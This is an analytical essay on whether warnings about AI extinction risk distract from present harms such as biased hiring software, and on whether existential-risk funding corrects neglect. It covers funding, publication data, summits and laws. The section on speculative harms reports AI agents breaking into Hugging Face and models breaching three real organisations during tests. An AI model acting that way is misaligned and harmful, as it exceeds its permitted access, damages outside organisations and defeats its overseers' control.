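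Later work has mostly supported the idea that issues compete. Winson Peng and Zhu examined about 60 years of the American public agenda, according to *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a summary from CCR, the research centre that Zhu directs. They allowed for issues helping one another or coexisting, but found that competition was more common.

Even when space is fixed, it isn't obvious which story an article about extinction will replace. An editor who gives AI one place on the front page may drop a piece about biased hiring software. Two aspects of one subject competed this way after the Sewol ferry sank in South Korea in 2014, when attention to the government's failings fell as attention to the ferry's owner rose. But warnings about extinction might convince the editor that AI deserves two places, in which case both AI stories could run and a report on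 farm subsidies might be dropped. Present harms could even gain attention from coverage of extinction, as the recession did from news about the Gulf.

Funding is less strictly limited than front-page space because budgets can grow, although Zhu treated government budgets as zero-sum by definition. After the anthrax letters, NIAID's budget grew even outside biodefence.

Legislators' time is harder to expand. If a committee has one day a year for AI and spends it on extinction, it won't hear about hiring software that year, even if every member is as worried about biased hiring as before. But if the committee would never have held a hearing on AI without the warnings about extinction, the hearing takes no time away from hiring software, and the committee might invite a witness who studies biased hiring when it otherwise wouldn't have.

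## The argument that existential risk distracts from AI's present harms

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation. The argument became common in 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton left Google and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Few people who made the argument offered evidence for it, and many who rejected it also offered none.

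### The critics' reasons

"Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, argued that stories about all-powerful machines encourage countries to race to build them, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also complained that a small group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate about how to regulate AI.

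Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased AI systems, called the extinction story a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. She asked why anyone should trust those who had switched from praising AI to warning about it. The philosopher David Thorstad said politicians also benefit, because talking about future catastrophe can draw attention away from their failure to deal with present problems.

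Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told El País in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that concentrating on it "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Four researchers writing in Noema in 2023 worried that this focus would make regulators, the public and other researchers slower to deal with mass surveillance and the military misuse of AI.

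The critics disagree about existential risk itself. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings by urging people to recognise science fiction presented as science. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a European campaign group, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets "outsized attention" when existing models already need rules. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object just as much to executives who promise that AI will save humanity.

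*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) distinguishes importance from urgency. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but a weaker one to a researcher who expects the danger in fifteen years and thinks preventing it will take ten.

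### Four supposed effects

Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and five colleagues set out the argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The table summarises their answers.

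| Supposed effect | Does it exist? | Did existential-risk talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. The money could help with both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly. Many academics and others also signed the extinction statement | Probably not. Executives already had power and money | Possibly, but the warnings also strengthen the case for regulation |
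| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful. Companies seem to use other strategies | Possibly, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI | Little evidence | Doubtful. California's governor vetoed a bill of this kind | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they allowed for some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One coauthor, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, whose campaigning gives him a stake in the answer. The other authors work at universities and a military academy. Parts of their argument are too generous to people who warn about extinction.

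Critics claim that warnings about existential risk attract investment in AI. ChatGPT explains the boom of 2023 better than any warning does, but fear of dangerous AI had helped OpenAI and DeepMind raise money long before that. This history supports the critics' claim, but it doesn't show that the warnings distract people from present harms. More investment can increase present harms by putting more products on the market, even if those harms get as much attention as before.

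Swoboda and colleagues also point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries, usually by playing risks down, so an AI executive who says his product might kill everyone is unusual. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list several ways he could benefit, including attracting investors and staff, and calling for regulation of some future superintelligence while avoiding rules on the products he sells now. An article in Scientific American accused company laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to misdirect regulators in this way, and academic ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* blamed journalists as well as executives. These accounts explain why a company might want to distract legislators, but they don't show that any company succeeded.

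There is little evidence on either side about how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and that its chief executive called the results unacceptable. This shows that a company will respond to a present harm that embarrasses it in public, but its lobbyists may have different priorities in private. Counting the subjects that AI companies raised in meetings with legislators before and after 2023 would be a better test.

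California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models in September 2024, having recently signed others on deepfakes and digital replicas of actors. He argued that the vetoed bill overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. Fear of catastrophe clearly didn't dominate the state's AI laws. But legislators worked on the vetoed bill for months, which may have left them less time for other risks.

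A critic also doesn't need to show all four effects. If executives did use talk of extinction to delay rules on hiring software, that would be a distraction even if investment had not risen.

### A disagreement about the size of the risk

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the *Nature* editorial. Both have led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were defending their own field. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, and they gave examples of how the risks are connected, such as addictive algorithms worsening a mental health crisis and leaving society less able to deal with every other threat. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give the first point some support, at least for what individuals say after reading a few headlines, but a committee with time for only one hearing still has to choose a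 topic.

Price and Connelly also objected that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggested commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident for every 10 million flights, as a rough guide, and thought that a technology that might kill everyone should be at least that safe. *Nature*'s editors had not shown that the risk from AI was anywhere near that low. But a government can't use this standard to decide how to divide its time, since engineered pandemics and nuclear war would also fail it.

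Bristow and colleagues think one of the main differences between the two communities is how likely each believes AI is to escape human control. Suppose a committee moves its only hearing on AI from hiring software to extinction. A member who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will call this a distraction, while one who puts it at one in ten may call it overdue. Both agree about what happened to the hearing, so better data on attention would not end their disagreement.

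Data can still show whether present harms lost attention. That question is worth answering separately, because even someone who is sure that extinction matters more might want to know the answer.

### Money for AI safety and AI ethics

Some critics argue that existential risk diverts resources as well as attention. They say that AI safety is better organised, recruits more students and places more sympathisers in influential jobs. As a result, they argue, money and talent go to speculative dangers while disadvantaged people wait for help with harms they already suffer. Bristow and colleagues report that some people in AI safety deny there is such an imbalance.

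Philanthropists do appear to give AI safety considerably more, but the available totals count very different things.

| Count | Amount | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's list of AI safety funders | About $570m | 2025 | Most known philanthropic funders, with some double counting |
| Humanity AI, a joint programme of ten American foundations | $500m | Five years from 2025 | Promises for work on democracy, jobs, education and the arts as well as security |
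| A joint promise by ten American foundations in November 2023 | Over $200m | None given | Work on AI's present harms, perhaps overlapping with Humanity AI |
| Ford and MacArthur grants to three AI ethics groups | About $6.8m | 2019 to 2023 | Only the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute |

The $570 million for AI safety is an attempt to count a whole field, while the roughly $100 million a year that Humanity AI has promised is for one programme. Neither figure includes what universities pay the lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists who study AI's social effects as part of their ordinary jobs. The ratio of these two figures is almost six, but the true ratio could be well below that, though it would be surprising if it were below one.

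An imbalance also doesn't show that work on present harms lost funding, since AI safety may simply have grown faster. The closest thing to a direct test is the grant data that Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, compiled in late 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues cite.

In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was about $110,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year.

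So the two groups' support from Ford rose when critics feared it would fall. But foundations plan grants months ahead, and three well-known groups may not be typical. Ford also isn't an existential-risk donor, so its grants can't show what Moskovitz and Tuna would have given to work on AI discrimination if they had never heard of extinction risk.

### Papers and the people who write them

Published research looks much more evenly divided than philanthropic money. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. The safety side had more authors, 9,634 compared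 with 7,264, and another 3,792 had work that matched both lists.

These counts probably understate AI safety's output. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which many AI safety researchers rely on. They also included two specialist conferences on AI ethics, with 1,473 papers between them before filtering, but only one on secure and trustworthy machine learning, with 130. However, "safety" in their study covers ordinary engineering problems, such as how a system handles unfamiliar data, and much of that research would be worth doing even for someone unconcerned about extinction.

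Their main finding is that the two communities rarely work together, which they call a schism. Among 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same community.

The division is real but less complete than that figure suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had work that matched both keyword lists, so they were in neither "pure" group. Roytburg and Miller also report separate figures for collaborations involving safety authors (73.5 per cent within the group) and ethics authors (68.2 per cent). Together, these produce the overall 83.1 per cent exactly if there are only two groups, so the calculation seems to leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to one side. Either way, the overall figure is weak evidence about the mixed authors, who are the largest group in the network.

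Roytburg and Miller argue that contact between the two communities depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between them. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with the divide. Stronger evidence of a divide is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

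The separation between the co-author networks of AI safety and AI ethics could fit the distraction argument or count against it. Established researchers seem unlikely to be leaving AI ethics for AI safety in large numbers, because more of them would then have co-authors in both fields. But new graduates might still choose AI safety because it has more fellowships, and co-authorship data would not show the AI ethics papers they would otherwise have written.

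Roytburg and Miller worry that each community gives governments an incomplete picture. They say that the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large panel of experts wrote for governments, largely neglects bias and fairness. That is an exaggeration, since the January 2025 edition has a section on bias and others on jobs, privacy and copyright. Their claim that UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics don't address long-term catastrophic risks is better supported.

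### Searches and followers

Grunewald also checked whether public interest in AI's present harms fell when the risk of extinction from AI was in the news in spring 2023. He compared Google searches for 14 people, organisations and topics connected with those harms before and after the peak in coverage. Searches rose for 11 of them, including "algorithmic bias", and fell for three. On Twitter, several prominent critics of the AI industry gained followers faster than before.

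ChatGPT had increased interest in AI generally, so a rise in searches about AI's present harms doesn't prove that talk of extinction contributed. Grunewald tried to control for this general interest with a statistical model. In the model, more searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender, but fewer for copyright and "AI ethics". The other ten effects were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

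Grunewald mentioned copyright as a possible exception to his reassuring conclusion, but the result for "AI ethics", though small, is arguably more relevant. His model also assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which he accepts is unrealistic. The extra followers are ambiguous evidence too, because some of the critics became better known by attacking the extinction story, and people who followed them for that argument may not have learned much about biased hiring software.

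These figures make a sudden collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely. They end in 2023, so they can't rule out a gradual decline since then.

### The Bletchley summit

The critics' best policy example is probably Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, because a two-day meeting can cover only so many topics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk. The fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness.

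More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and campaign groups, signed an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges, though Meta had its own reasons to resist talk of catastrophe. In London that week, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

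The organisers had said from the start that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought other international bodies and national governments could best deal with them. That is a reasonable way to divide the work if those bodies and governments do their part. A country can use its own laws to deal with bias in its hiring software, whereas an engineered pandemic would cross borders.

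Existential-risk donors may well have shaped the summit's agenda, since organisations linked to effective altruism were gaining influence in London. But the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and ChatGPT had alarmed many officials who had no connection with any donor. Without the warnings about extinction, Sunak might have held a summit on present harms, but it seems more likely that he would have held none. In that case, the roundtable on fairness was a small gain for attention to present harms.

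### Why Britain's institute dropped bias

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government announced that the institute would now focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

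The timing of this change suggests a cause other than distraction, although the distraction argument does predict that a body that began with extreme risks would end up dropping bias. Donald Trump had returned to office the month before, and his vice-president, J. D. Vance, had just told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States refused to sign that summit's declaration. The British government was also trying to present AI as a source of economic growth.

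Existential-risk donors had no obvious reason to want "safety" removed from the name. The new priorities also don't fit the division between present and future harms, because criminals already use AI to commit fraud and make images of child abuse. The institute's early focus on extreme risks may still have made it easier to drop work on bias, since fewer of its staff would have specialised in bias.

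American policy changed more abruptly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered discrimination, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Trump, whose administration wanted less regulation of any kind, revoked it on his first day back in office, which was a setback both for people focused on present harms and for those focused on existential risk.

### Laws that cover both kinds of harm

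Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Mandatory outside audits are a good example, because an auditor with access to a model could test it for racial bias and for willingness to help build a weapon. A regulator with one team of auditors would still have to decide which test to run first.

The European Union's AI Act addresses both kinds of harm. It regulates AI used in hiring and other sensitive decisions, and it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The first draft, in 2021, was mostly about particular uses of AI. Legislators later added the rules for general-purpose models and kept the rules on hiring.

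People who weren't worried about extinction also wanted general-purpose AI to be included. Bristow and colleagues cite an open letter making that request as an example of cooperation between people focused on existential risk and people focused on present harms.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the EU has since postponed the rules on hiring and other high-risk uses until at least December 2027. Slow progress on the technical standards businesses would need, and their complaints about cost, explain the delay better than a shift in attention to future risks does. The law that postponed the hiring rules also added bans on using AI to make intimate images of people and child abuse material, both of which are present harms.

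California has kept passing both kinds of law since Newsom's veto. In 2025 he signed one that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and another on companion chatbots, after reports of harm to teenagers. The two kinds of law may still compete for legislators' time. But where rules on present harms were weakened or delayed, pressure from businesses and governments hostile to regulation explains it better than existential-risk funding does.

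### When a speculative harm happens

In 2023, *Nature*'s editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks". Most readers at the time would probably have counted an unauthorised attack by AI agents among the narratives. In late July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

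Bristow and colleagues warned in 2024 that "near term" and "long term" were misleading labels. They pointed out that bias will persist for the foreseeable future and that failures to control AI might do significant damage within a decade. Such failures did significant damage about two years later.

The break-ins make it harder to dismiss research on controlling AI agents as a distraction from real harms. They don't show that AI will cause extinction. An agent that can get into a company's servers is still far less capable than one that can defeat every attempt to stop it, so the break-ins don't refute critics who think the worst forecasts are fanciful.

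The incidents also raised questions that AI ethics researchers have asked for years, such as who is liable when an AI system injures someone who never agreed to use it. Donors had funded Redwood Research's expertise because they feared a future catastrophe, and Redwood used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack, a harm that had already happened.

Break-ins can still draw attention away from biased hiring software, but both are present harms. A legislator with time for one hearing might prefer to question the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face, because that story is more dramatic than a rejected job application.

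## The argument that existential-risk funding draws attention to neglected risks

Defenders of existential-risk funding argue that, contrary to what critics claim, it draws attention to neglected risks, some of which hardly anyone studied before the money arrived. They say that some severe risks receive too little research, that other funders have little reason to correct this, and that existential-risk donors do correct it, both by paying for research and by spreading the idea that a disaster could end humanity.

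### Why other funders might hold back

Suppose a $100 million programme would prevent, on average, $1 billion of pandemic damage worldwide. A country that would suffer 5 per cent of that damage would save only $50 million, so it would lose money by paying for the programme alone, even though the worldwide benefit would be ten times the cost. When Open Philanthropy looked into the field in 2014, it suspected that governments and companies lacked enough incentive to deal with unlikely risks whose consequences many countries would share.

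Many of the people who would benefit from lower existential risk haven't been born. Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary*, a guide for donors last updated in 2019, points out that future generations can't vote or pay for their own protection. How much this matters depends on how much future people count. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* supposes that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about 10 million billion lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average, compared with about 80 if we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive now.

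The claim that existential risks are neglected rests partly on a disputed moral view, that we owe much to people who may never exist. Anyone who doubts that view has reason to focus on people alive today, as does a politician who answers to today's voters. But the claim doesn't depend entirely on that view. According to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), the risk researcher Seth Baum concluded that near-term benefits alone would justify most measures against global catastrophes.

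Governments also tend to act on a risk after it has caused a disaster, and human extinction has never happened. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls this problem the "tragedy of the uncommons". As Jehn and colleagues summarise it, people take less notice of dangers they have never experienced, and a huge number of deaths moves them less than the story of a single death. The threat of punishment also does little to deter a crime that would destroy the courts.

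There is some evidence that ordinary funders have only weak reasons to address a risk before it causes a disaster. American biodefence spending rose about eighteenfold after the anthrax letters of 2001. A study of the United Nations' digital library found that 69 per cent of its mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war, the only such hazard with a precedent like Hiroshima. But funders sometimes act without a disaster to prompt them. Scientists have studied asteroid impacts for decades, although no asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, and Britain set up its AI Safety Institute before any AI disaster.

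### Dung beetles and human extinction

Bostrom's best-known evidence of neglect is a search of Scopus, a database of academic papers, that returned 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. His colleague Anders Sandberg made a similar comparison, which Vox repeated. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of a 2021 book by Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, reran the search with additional terms. A forum post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, had already tried the search on Google Scholar.

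| Search | Dung beetles | "Human extinction" | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, Scopus, published 2013 | 900 | under 50 | none given |
| Forum post, Google Scholar, February 2019, papers since 2018 | 1,830 | 449 | 940 with "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" added |
| Schuster and Woods, Scopus, March 2020 | 2,103 | 100 | "genocide" 7,166; "extinction" 138,280 |
| Schuster and Woods, JSTOR | none given | 66,809 | "genocide" 43,926; "extinction" 134,089 |

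The comparison depends on the search terms. On Google Scholar, dung beetles had about four times as many results, but adding two phrases to the search cut the ratio to two to one. On Scopus, dung beetles had far fewer results than genocide.

Some of the larger numbers are nearly meaningless. Schuster and Woods acknowledge that psychologists use "extinction" for the fading of a learned response, and many of the other papers must be about animals. The JSTOR figure for human extinction is half the figure for extinction of every kind, which is implausible. The search probably picked up any article containing both "human" and "extinction".

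Whether genocide belongs in the count is a philosophical question. Bostrom excludes it from existential risk because it affects one group rather than all of humanity. Schuster and Woods find this callous. They argue that people who commit genocide want to remake humanity permanently, which would fit Bostrom's definition. Even if they are right, a health ministry can't learn how to stop an engineered virus from a history of the Rwandan genocide, so 7,166 papers on genocide don't fill the gap Bostrom complained about.

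Their better objection is that nuclear war, pandemics and biological weapons each have a huge literature of their own. Bostrom counts all of these as possible existential risks, but his search for "human extinction" would miss a paper that models the smoke from burning cities without using that phrase.

The two Scopus searches also allow a rough comparison over time. Papers on dung beetles outnumbered papers that use the phrase "human extinction" by at least 18 to 1 in Bostrom's search and by 21 to 1 in 2020, after several years of large grants. Both counts had at least doubled between the searches.

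Neglectedness compares the resources a problem receives with its size, so even a perfect count of papers would not measure it. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on a disease that kills a million people a year, and the same amount on a catastrophe that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. The disease gets $1,000 per death. The catastrophe would kill 8 million people a year on average, so it gets $125 per expected death and is eight times as neglected as the disease. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, it would get $125,000 per expected death, and the disease would be the more neglected problem.

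People who disagree about the probability of a risk will therefore disagree about how neglected it is, even if they agree on how much is spent on it. The worried specialists and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise gave probability estimates for AI risk that differed by a factor of about 170, so their measures of how neglected it is would differ by about the same factor.

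### Well-studied risks with neglected worst cases

There can be 10,000 papers about a disease but only five about what would happen if half the nurses died. Searching for the disease by name would make it look thoroughly studied, even though that scenario had received little attention.

The physicist Adrian Kent made this point about climate change in his 2000 paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He wrote that people widely recognised the costs of global warming but had given little thought to the small chance of a catastrophic change. He thought the same was true of biodiversity, where the loss of species got some attention and a collapse of the global ecosystem got almost none.

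In the British government's 2006 Stern Review of the economics of climate change, Stern assumed that humanity had a one in 1,000 chance of going extinct each year, or nearly 10 per cent over a century, according to notes that Open Philanthropy published with its 2014 review. Mainstream economists were therefore considering extinction without help from existential-risk donors, but they assumed this important number instead of researching it.

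It can be reasonable to have little research specifically on worst cases, since they may be very unlikely and other work may also help with them. A faster way of making vaccines, for example, would help in both mild and severe pandemics. But the strongest form of the claim that research neglects severe risks is that the total number of papers on a subject doesn't show whether its worst cases deserve more work.

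### What the field has published

If existential-risk funding corrects neglect, research on neglected dangers should have grown. Jehn and colleagues searched an open database in July 2024 for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They grouped documents with similar reference lists and dropped the groups on unrelated subjects, since doctors, for example, may call an illness an existential risk to a patient. This left ten groups, from which they selected 1,105 documents for review.

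The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, far faster than science as a whole. Some of these documents only mention the terms in passing, but Jehn and colleagues report the same trend in a separate collection of papers that researchers tagged by hand.

This fits the defenders' account, though it doesn't show how much of the growth donors caused. Several popular books spread the idea of existential risk in the same years, and some of the growth may be existing work under a new label. The totals also depend heavily on the search terms. A keyword count of AI safety papers found 3,813 in 2025, about 25 times what Jehn and colleagues found for all catastrophic risks combined in 2023.

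AI accounts for about a quarter of the documents each year, and climate change for slightly less. Nuclear war doesn't form a group of its own, and very few documents cover asteroids or ecosystem collapse. AI's real share is probably higher, because much of the technical work appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum rather than in journals.

Critics could say that donors' interests shape the field's priorities more than neglect does. A defender could answer that nuclear war and ecosystems already had large research communities, so it made sense to concentrate on a danger that had none. That answer is fairly convincing for nuclear war but less so for ecosystem collapse. Many ecologists study ecosystems, but Jehn and colleagues call ecosystem collapse surprisingly under-researched as a global catastrophe.

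Research on feeding people after a global disaster is the best example of a topic that the idea of existential risk helped create. It began in 2015 with two papers on how to produce food if a volcanic eruption or nuclear war blocked the sunlight. Most later work, including studies of protein from microbes and of how to eat leaves, builds on those papers. An agriculture ministry seems unlikely to fund this research. But a group at the University of Helsinki studies food shocks of a similar size without using the vocabulary of existential risk, so some of the work might have happened anyway.

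A few people write most of the papers on this topic, which makes the research fragile. The wider field is also concentrated. Authors in the United States and Britain produce about 60 per cent of its publications, so governments elsewhere have few local experts to ask, although a global catastrophe would affect them too. Many of the most prolific authors have worked at four institutes, one of which has closed, and around three-quarters of authors are men.

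Open Philanthropy funded this study, and several of its authors work at institutes it describes. This gave them some reason to report a thriving field, so their findings about the field's gaps and narrow membership are more credible.

### Effects on neighbouring fields

The benefits could also spread to scientists who never call their subject existential risk. Climate research is the most likely place for this, because Jehn and colleagues found that the climate papers shared references with all the other groups. But those papers were mostly by catastrophic-risk researchers writing about the climate, and only two examined what an existential risk from climate change would be. The economist Martin Weitzman published his well-known paper on catastrophic climate change in 2009, before existential-risk research had much money. A 2022 paper on extreme warming, led by Luke Kemp of the Cambridge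 centre, is a clearer case of the field influencing climate research, though one paper isn't enough to show that climate scientists changed their priorities.

Nuclear winter is the idea that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Scientists raised it during the Cold War, long before Bostrom defined existential risk, and most research on nuclear war still shares few references with existential-risk research. Existential-risk donors could still have influenced this work, since a climate modeller can take their grants without citing existential-risk papers.

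Pandemic research did increase suddenly, but Covid caused the increase. In 2020 the number of catastrophic-risk documents about pandemics rose, while the number in every other group fell or stayed the same, and the field's total fell. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers dropped other topics to work on the pandemic. Life scientists did the same, so this looks like an ordinary response to a disaster.

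The donors' stronger argument is that they were interested in pandemics before COVID-19. In 2019, Founders Pledge recommended biosecurity work at Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and its list of useful measures included disease surveillance, vaccines and spare ventilator capacity. Many governments had neglected this risk and soon regretted it. Showing that the grants improved preparedness would require evidence of what those organisations changed.

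### Funding and framing

A donor can fund a vaccine laboratory that never mentions human extinction. Jehn and colleagues' search finds papers that use the vocabulary of extinction, whoever funded them, and misses funded work that doesn't. It even missed one of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested the framing in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey used 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

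Jobs did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says it was the weakest theme "across all demographics".

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about things outside their own experience. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Weapons of mass destruction did better than extinction in the survey, which suggests that people will listen to warnings about mass death if they can picture the cause.

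The test ranks messages only by relative appeal, and respondents did not have to sign a petition or call a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written sentence could greatly affect a theme's result, as it did for mental health. The researchers work for communications and policy groups that want the public to demand regulation, so they have practical reasons to find out which messages work, but they also had a strategy to recommend.

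Other evidence suggests that warnings do raise awareness. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI got wide press coverage. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants who read headlines about extinction came to think AI more capable of causing it. During the Cold War, many people had never heard of nuclear winter but became very worried when they did, which helped the disarmament movement. In polls, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but that figure has held steady, so it doesn't show that recent warnings increased concern.

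These findings are compatible, because people can learn about a danger and still do nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the famous warnings and rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Research also needs far fewer supporters than a mass movement. Talk of extinction can build a research field if it persuades 2,000 programmers and a few rich donors, even if it bores most voters.

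Trippenbach and colleagues, who also worry about extinction, advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. If campaigners follow that advice, money given out of fear of extinction will pay for publicity about AI's present harms, contrary to the distraction argument.

### When a risk stops being neglected

Founders Pledge compares donors to venture capitalists, who can make unusually large returns in big markets with few competitors. But a successful donor attracts other donors to the field, and by the same reasoning, the first donor should then leave it.

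If each doubling of a field's budget does about the same amount of good, an extra dollar does less good as the budget grows. Manifund roughly estimates that AI safety philanthropy was about $570 million in 2025 and could reach $1.85 billion in 2026. An extra dollar would then do less than a third as much good in 2026 as in 2025. Philanthropy for nuclear security was perhaps $30 million in 2024. If it has stayed there, AI risk had to be about 19 times as important as nuclear risk in 2025 for an extra dollar to do as much good there, and would have to be about 62 times as important in 2026.

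Those ratios leave out governments' heavy spending on nuclear security and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and counting either would change the answer. They also don't show whether the danger has grown faster than the budget, as people alarmed by AI's recent progress believe it has. And a young field may need to reach a certain size before it achieves much, in which case early dollars do less good than later ones.

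A donor deciding whether to leave a field altogether needs a different number, the amount of funding that would remain. For AI safety in 2025, that was about $160 million without Coefficient Giving, plus whatever other funders would have added to fill the gap. Coefficient could find out how much they would add by announcing a gradual cut in its share of one topic's funding and tracking how much others gave. It shouldn't rely on its grantees to say when to leave, because researchers who report that their topic is no longer neglected may lose their jobs.

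The original reasons for neglecting a risk are a better guide to whether it is still neglected than the size of its budget. Donor spending doesn't change the fact that future people can't vote. But since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, governments and companies have had a precedent for AI agents attacking real organisations, and they have their own reasons to pay for research on preventing such attacks. A donor could leave more of that work to them and fund the study of failures that haven't happened yet.
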